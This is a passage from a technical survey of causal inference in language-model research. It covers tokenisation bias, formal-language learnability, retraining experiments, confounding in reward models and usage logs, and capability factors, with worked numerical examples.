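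*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses *regression discontinuity*, comparing candidate tokens just above and below the vocabulary cut-off. The candidate ranked 31,999 enters the vocabulary and the one ranked 32,001 doesn't, although they are about equally common. Comparing all words inside and outside the vocabulary would confound the effect of tokenisation with that of frequency.

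Suppose that a candidate's average log-probability falls by 0.1 for every 1,000 places in the ranking, and that having its own token adds 2:

| Rank | Own token? | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | Yes | −6 |
| Just inside 32,000 | Yes | −7 |
| Just outside 32,000 | No | −9 |
| 42,000 | No | −10 |

Comparing the first and last rows gives a difference of 4, half of which comes from rank. The jump at the cut-off gives the correct effect of 2.

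This requires *continuity*, meaning that if tokenisation made no difference, the average log-probability would change smoothly across the cut-off. The assumption is plausible because nobody picks a vocabulary size to include or exclude particular words. Few candidates lie right at the cut-off, so the researchers fitted lines to a window of 5,000 candidates around it. Their estimates were unstable with windows below 500 and became stable with at least 1,000 candidates on each side.

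In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cut-off and −10.60 just outside. The gap of 2.88 means that having its own token makes a string of characters about 18 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The gap was similar at 340 million parameters and didn't shrink during training, so scale may not remove it.

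The estimate applies to strings near the cut-off. Lesci and colleagues suggest that it extends further because the fitted lines were almost flat. But a word like "the" is far from any realistic cut-off, so there is no comparable string without its own token. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000 than with one of 32,000, possibly because strings near the smaller cut-off are more common and the model sees them more often in training.

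### Corpora that have a property and corpora made to have it

None of these studies can compare its estimate with a known true effect. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) made that comparison possible by generating the training text themselves. They used *probabilistic automata*, simple machines that move between states at random and emit a symbol at each move. They studied how a model's error on one part of an automaton depends on how often that part appears in training.

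They built corpora in two ways. In the correlational version, they let many automata generate text and recorded how often the chosen state or symbol happened to appear. In the causal version, they altered the sampling so that each corpus had a chosen number of appearances. The automaton is a confounder, because it affects both the count and how hard the text is to learn:

```
automaton → corpus → trained model → error
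automaton ─────────────────────────→ error
```

Suppose half of all automata are easy, with an error of 0.1 when the symbol is rare, and half are hard, with an error of 0.5. If 90% of the corpora in which the symbol happens to be rare come from easy automata, the average error across those corpora is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. Making the symbol rare in corpora from every automaton gives the correct average, 0.30.

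In experiments on random automata with 50 states, the causal error fell steadily as a symbol became more common. The correlational error rose until the symbol appeared about 250 times, then fell. Anyone relying on the correlational error would have wrongly concluded that, up to that point, more examples made the symbol harder to learn. The error rose because the automata that naturally produced few examples were easier to learn.

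In another experiment, the researchers kept one automaton's layout fixed and changed only its probabilities. They plotted eight of its 40 states. At three of these, the two estimates differed nearly tenfold or more when there were few examples. At another, the curves ran almost parallel, and at another they converged as examples became more common. So no single correction would have fixed the correlational results.

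Some of the gap in that experiment may come from which automata the researchers happened to draw, since they used 400 sets of probabilities for the correlational curves and only 10 for the causal ones. Forcing a corpus to visit a state more often also changes more than the count, because the strings will usually be longer.

The comparison measures the error from using raw correlations, not the error from back-door adjustment. Here the automaton is the only confounder and the researchers know it exactly, so adjusting for it would be valid in principle. Limited overlap would make this difficult, because an automaton's chance of producing a given count falls exponentially as that count moves away from its usual one. With natural text, the confounder is also hidden, because nobody knows the process that generated the text.

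### Observational estimates and retraining

Retraining part of a real model is a more direct check. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did this in *Rewriting History* (2025) with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text and checkpoints are public. They picked facts that a model had just learned, replaced the documents it might have learned them from, and repeated that stretch of training with everything else in the same order.

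The researchers replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The models then learned fewer of the facts, as expected from the observational work, but their accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer. They stopped learning the facts completely only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which was 17% to 44% of the text.

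Many exam questions don't reduce to a subject and an object, so for these the researchers removed the 1,000 most relevant documents per question. They found them either by keywords or by comparing numerical representations of the texts. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Model size | Same data again | Keyword matches removed | Representation matches removed | Most common answer |
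|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| SciQ (science) | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

The "same data again" column is an important control. The researchers chose only questions that the original models had answered correctly. Models retrained on identical text still scored 10 to 20 points lower, which the researchers attribute to noise from spreading the work over many processors. If they had compared the edited runs with the original models, they would have wrongly attributed that loss to the missing documents.

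Nadkarni and colleagues also swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions. This reduced the models' gender bias, consistent with earlier work linking that bias to the gender of pronouns in such documents.

Retraining and observational studies agreed on the direction of the effect for both facts and gender bias. But the researchers tested relationships that earlier work had already reported, so their results don't measure how often the two methods agree or how often a newly discovered correlation would hold up. In the automata case, even the direction was wrong.

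The sizes can't be compared either. The 18.5 points for BERT describe how often a finished model prefers one object to another, whereas the OLMo results describe whether a model learns a fact during a few hundred steps early in training, when it may already have learned part of that fact from previous batches. Removing a document also removes everything else in it, so even these experiments don't isolate the effect of two names appearing together.

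A proper comparison would estimate many effects both ways, using the same model and the same facts for each pair of estimates. Experiments that need less compute could make that practical. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes ten experiments conducted within a single training run of 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments reproduced several earlier results on memorisation, test questions leaking into training data, and deliberately planted text. One experiment could in principle change another's result, which would violate non-interference, but such interactions were negligible in tests based on further training.

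## Preference labels and usage logs

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Many also collect ratings from everyday use to compare models. In both cases, the person judging the answer has often also chosen the prompt or the model. Factors such as expertise or taste may influence both the choice and the judgement, which makes them hidden confounders.

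### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label that records which answer a person preferred. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

```
P(person prefers y to y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))
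```

Here x is the prompt, y and y' are the answers, and r is the reward model's score. If y scores 2 and y' scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers y is 73%. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so the data can't determine how good an answer is in absolute terms.

In causal terms, the treatment is the prompt together with its two answers, and the outcome is the label. To avoid confounding, who judges must therefore be unrelated to what they judge. Randomly assigning prompts to people would ensure this, but people often judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do.

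Suppose half of all users are experts, who prefer the technical answer 80% of the time, and the other half prefer it 30% of the time. If experts write 90% of the specialised questions, technical answers will win 75% of the comparisons on those questions. If all users judged them, technical answers would win 55%. The difference in reward would be 1.10 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

A developer who wants to serve only the people now asking these questions should use the 75%. But if patients begin to ask the same questions, the reward model will still score technical answers higher, although most patients prefer plain ones.

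### Breaking the link between prompt and objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied a similar problem using HH-RLHF, a public dataset with two parts. In one part, people asked for assistance and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, and the labels mark the less harmful answer as preferred. Other researchers had already added synthetic labels to each part based on the other part's objective.

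This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons that differed in how often the type of prompt matched the judge's objective. A share of 50% means that the two are unrelated, and 100% reproduces the original data. They trained three reward models on each set, and told all three the judge's objective:

- The *base* model takes the objective as one more input alongside the text.
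- The *multihead* model first computes a representation of the text without using the objective, then has a separate output for each objective.
- The *adversarial* model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the representation. Training penalises representations that make this easy.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on new comparisons where prompt type and objective did not match, such as a judge who wants helpfulness reading answers to a harmful request:

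| Matched comparisons in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

On matched comparisons, accuracy rose slightly as the link got stronger, from 60.9% to 64.1% for the base model and from 66.3% to 68.4% for the adversarial one. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would therefore have seen an improvement.

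The adversarial model did best as long as the training data contained some mismatched comparisons. When there were none, no design helped, because the overlap assumption failed. The adversarial penalty, like concept erasure, also risks removing useful information. Whether a request is harmful affects which answer is better, but the model could lose that information because the penalty applies to everything that predicts the objective.

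Because the models were given each judge's objective, the experiment shows the damage from poor overlap when the confounder is *measured*. Real preference data rarely record the judge's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their reasons, or inferring their objectives from other information about them, which would give the analyst a proxy for the objective.

### Reward misidentification

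A reward model can also credit the wrong feature of an answer even when the judges aren't the cause. Jeremy Tien and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 and called it *reward misidentification*. In their simulated tasks, learned rewards predicted new preferences well but led to poor behaviour when a system optimised them, because optimisation pushed the system into situations unlike the training data.

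Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show how correlated features contribute to this. They used answers scored separately for truthfulness and instruction-following, and computed each preference from a fixed formula that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾. They then varied the correlation between the two features in training. The harder test used only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

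As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on those pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. On pairs like the training data, it stayed between 67.6% and 69.3%. In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63.

Pairs in which each answer scores higher on a different feature show how people trade one feature against the other, and they become scarcer as the correlation ρ between the features rises. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, these pairs make up ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of the total, which is 50% at ρ = 0 and 14% at ρ = 0.9. More data would eventually help, because some of these pairs remain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would rather create informative pairs by generating answers that differ in one feature.

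### A log, a small experiment and replayed outputs

Usage logs have the same problem when people choose their own model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, treat the model's output as a mediator between the choice of model and the user's rating:

```
user → model → output → rating
user ─────────────────→ rating
```

"User" stands for everything about the person that the log doesn't record. The prompt and any attached documents can affect everything in the graph, but the log records them.

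Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with two other sources. One is a small experiment in which the software picks the model at random. The other is a simulator, which reruns any of the models on stored prompts. They make five assumptions:

1. In the experiment, chance alone decides which model a person gets.
2. A rerun produces each output as often as the model would in real use, and the experiment could have produced the same outputs.
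3. The rating of an output depends on the prompt, the output and the user in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
4. Once the prompt and the model are fixed, the user's hidden characteristics do not affect the output.
5. The experiment's prompts come from the population of interest.

The graph also requires the model to affect the rating only through its output. This assumption fails if users rate identical text higher when it comes from a famous company's model, or lower when it comes from a slow one.

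The proof defines r*(x, m) as the average rating that output m receives for prompt x in the experiment, and has four steps:

1. By the first and fourth assumptions, the output reveals nothing about who is rating it, beyond what the prompt reveals. So r* averages over the ordinary mix of users for that prompt.
2. By the third assumption, r*(x, m) is also the average rating the output would receive if everyone had to use the model that produced it.
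3. By the second assumption, rerunning model a on prompt x and averaging r* over the outputs gives the model's expected rating on that prompt.
4. By the fifth assumption, averaging over the experiment's prompts gives the model's expected rating overall.

```
value of a on prompt x = E[r*(x, M)],  M drawn by rerunning a on x
value of a overall     = the same quantity, averaged over prompts
```

The log can't replace the experiment in the first step. Suppose half of all users are easy to please and would rate a certain summary 0.8, while the rest would rate it 0.4. Its average rating in the experiment is 0.6. If 80% of the people who choose the model that wrote it are easy to please, its average rating in the log is 0.72, and collecting more data of the same kind won't change that.

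Jin and Syrgkanis overstate the case when they say that identification is impossible without randomisation, however large the log. Their own graph satisfies the front-door criterion, so the log would be enough if different models often wrote identical text. Models almost never do, except in very short answers, so randomisation is necessary in practice.

The replays contribute less to identification than readers may infer from the theorem. The theorem covers only models that were in the experiment, and the plain average of each such model's experimental ratings is already an unbiased estimate of its overall value. The replays make it possible to share ratings across models, since a rating of one model's summary is evidence about a similar summary by another. This is valuable when ratings are scarce. The smallest experiment Jin and Syrgkanis simulated had 20 ratings for 20 models, or about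 one each.

### Six ways to use the log

Although the log doesn't identify the effect, it can make the estimate more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods of predicting ratings from text. In the main test, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles, and a language model graded each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Four types of simulated user weighted these grades differently. Jin and Syrgkanis sampled both the logs and the experiments from this pool.

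Each method recommended a system for each new article. Its *regret* is the gap between the best available summary's score and the score of the one it recommended. These are the results over 48 settings, where extra regret is relative to the best method in each setting:

| Method | Use of the log | Average rank | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Fits log and experiment together, and uses the experiment to choose the log's weight | 2.04 | 4.8% |
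| OBS-Only | Fits the log and ignores the experiment | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Fits the log, then corrects the result using the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits the log, then fits the remaining errors using both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of the texts from the log, then fits the experiment's ratings to it | 5.62 | 77.6% |

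The log helped mainly when there were few experimental ratings. With 2,000 log entries and 20 experimental ratings, EXP-Only had a regret of 0.0170, against 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 ratings, EXP-Only did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

These differences are small compared with the noise. EXP-Only doesn't use the log, yet with 20 ratings and a log of 20,000 entries, its regret was 0.0140 instead of 0.0170.

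OBS-Only came second even though it does not correct for confounding, probably because the simulated confounding seldom changed which summary looked best for a given article. The test is therefore weak evidence about logs with severe confounding.

The ranking of methods also depends on the estimand. Representation-EXP was the worst method for choosing a system for each article but the best for estimating each system's average value. Its root mean squared error for these averages was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for CVCI and OBS-Only and 0.084 for EXP-Only.

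A second test used real software problems and proposed fixes. The researchers varied how much the score depended on whether a fix worked, as opposed to its size and how narrowly it targeted the problem. Compared with the better of OBS-Only and CVCI, Representation-EXP had 0.0039 lower regret when success had no weight and 0.0415 higher regret when it had full weight. Representation-EXP had learned its description of the fixes from statistics that barely predicted whether they worked.

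In a further simulation where the researchers knew the true ratings, CVCI performed best at every strength of confounding with 20,000 log entries and 20 experimental ratings. With 100 experimental ratings, EXP-Only performed best at five of the six strengths. None of these tests used both a real deployment log and a real randomised experiment, a test that Jin and Syrgkanis leave to future work.

### Conversations and personal assistants

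The fourth assumption fails once a conversation has more than one turn. Suppose a programmer spots a bug in the first answer and asks for a correction, while a beginner accepts the answer as it is. The programmer ends up with better code, so the user's expertise has affected the output. That expertise may also affect the rating.

Replaying another model on the first prompt doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how the user would have responded to the new answer. A language model could play the user, but it might react differently from a person, as Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers did. Researchers can still run a randomised experiment by randomly assigning a model for the whole conversation and comparing average ratings, but they lose the precision that replays provide.

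Personalisation is easier to handle in principle. An assistant's memory of a user's past requests affects its output, but if the log stores everything the assistant received, that memory is part of the prompt and the assumption can still hold. If the log omits the memory, a replay will produce answers that the user would not have seen.

### Using the model's own randomness

Logs also contain some randomness even without a designed experiment, because language models usually sample their answers. A user who got a friendly reply could have got a neutral one to the same prompt. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) use this randomness in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* to estimate how a feature of the content affects users.

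In the simplest version, the system samples two replies, shows one at random and stores the other. The analyst keeps only the pairs in which one reply is friendly and the other neutral:

```
effect = E[Y | friendly shown, neutral stored]
       − E[Y | neutral shown, friendly stored]
```

Each of these users saw a randomly chosen reply, so the two groups have the same mix of users on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. The analyst therefore doesn't need to model why some users tend to get friendlier replies.

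Suppose half of all users are chatty and half are in a hurry:

| Users | Chance of a friendly reply | Satisfied if friendly | Satisfied if neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Hurried | 50% | 40% | 50% |

In a raw comparison, 72% of users are satisfied after a friendly reply and 55% after a neutral one, so friendliness seems to add 17 points. In the mixed pairs, the figures are 53% for friendly replies and 58% for neutral ones, an effect of −5 points.

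The average effect over all users is zero, because the gain for chatty users cancels the loss for hurried ones. The estimate of −5 is correct for a different population, in which hurried users count for more because half of their pairs are mixed, compared with only 18% of chatty users' pairs. Someone who always gets friendly replies doesn't count at all. Adding the unmixed pairs back would not fix this, because it would bring back the confounding.

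Athey and colleagues stress that the estimate is for friendly replies as the system actually writes them, so it includes the effect of length if those replies are also longer. They consider this the relevant estimate for a company deciding whether to make its system friendlier. But telling a model to be friendlier could change its replies in ways that picking the friendlier of two samples would not.

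An analyst can generate the second reply later, provided that the log contains the full prompt and the same model version is still available with the same settings. The analyst can check whether these conditions hold by comparing the new samples with the replies that users originally saw. Among prompts for which 30% of the new samples are friendly, about 30% of the original replies should be friendly too.

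This approach can also work in the middle of a conversation, because everything said so far is part of the prompt for the next reply. It can't show which of two models is better when users choose between them, because the random variation is within each model. For that, Athey and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment that sends each prompt to both models, shows the user one reply at random and asks for a rating. They illustrate their method with a worked linear example, so how well it performs on real chatbot logs is still unknown.

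### Model size and capability factors

Benchmarks avoid these problems by giving every model the same questions, but model size may confound comparisons across benchmarks. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so scores on quite different tests rise together.

Some researchers interpret such patterns with latent factor models, which psychologists developed to study human abilities. These models explain many scores by a few unmeasured factors plus error, and researchers label each factor as a capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors often stand in for model size. In one earlier study of 29 language models, a factor labelled "Comprehension" correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. In another, of 591 language models, one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

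Kearns's alternative includes size as a cause of the capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. Kearns fitted it to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, mostly reasoning puzzles. The dominant factor that seemed to track size disappeared, and the alternative fitted better than an ordinary factor model after allowing for complexity. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method based on *scaling laws*, which predict performance from size.

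The earlier figures suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Size accounts for about half of the variation in the comprehension factor (a correlation of 0.70) and only 25% of the variation in the other study's general factor. If size were the only common cause, scores on different tests would be unrelated among models of the same size.

A factor that follows model size may also be a real capability. Larger models could be better at many tasks because they have some general ability that smaller ones lack. Kearns's model can't show whether this is so, and Kearns says that the model does not support causal inference.

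Whether to adjust for size depends on the question. Size is a confounder if the question is whether better mathematics makes a model better at programming. But if the question is how capable a model is, adjusting for size would remove the part of its ability that came from its size. Adjusting for size also leaves other common causes in place, such as the quality of the training data and whether it contained the test questions.
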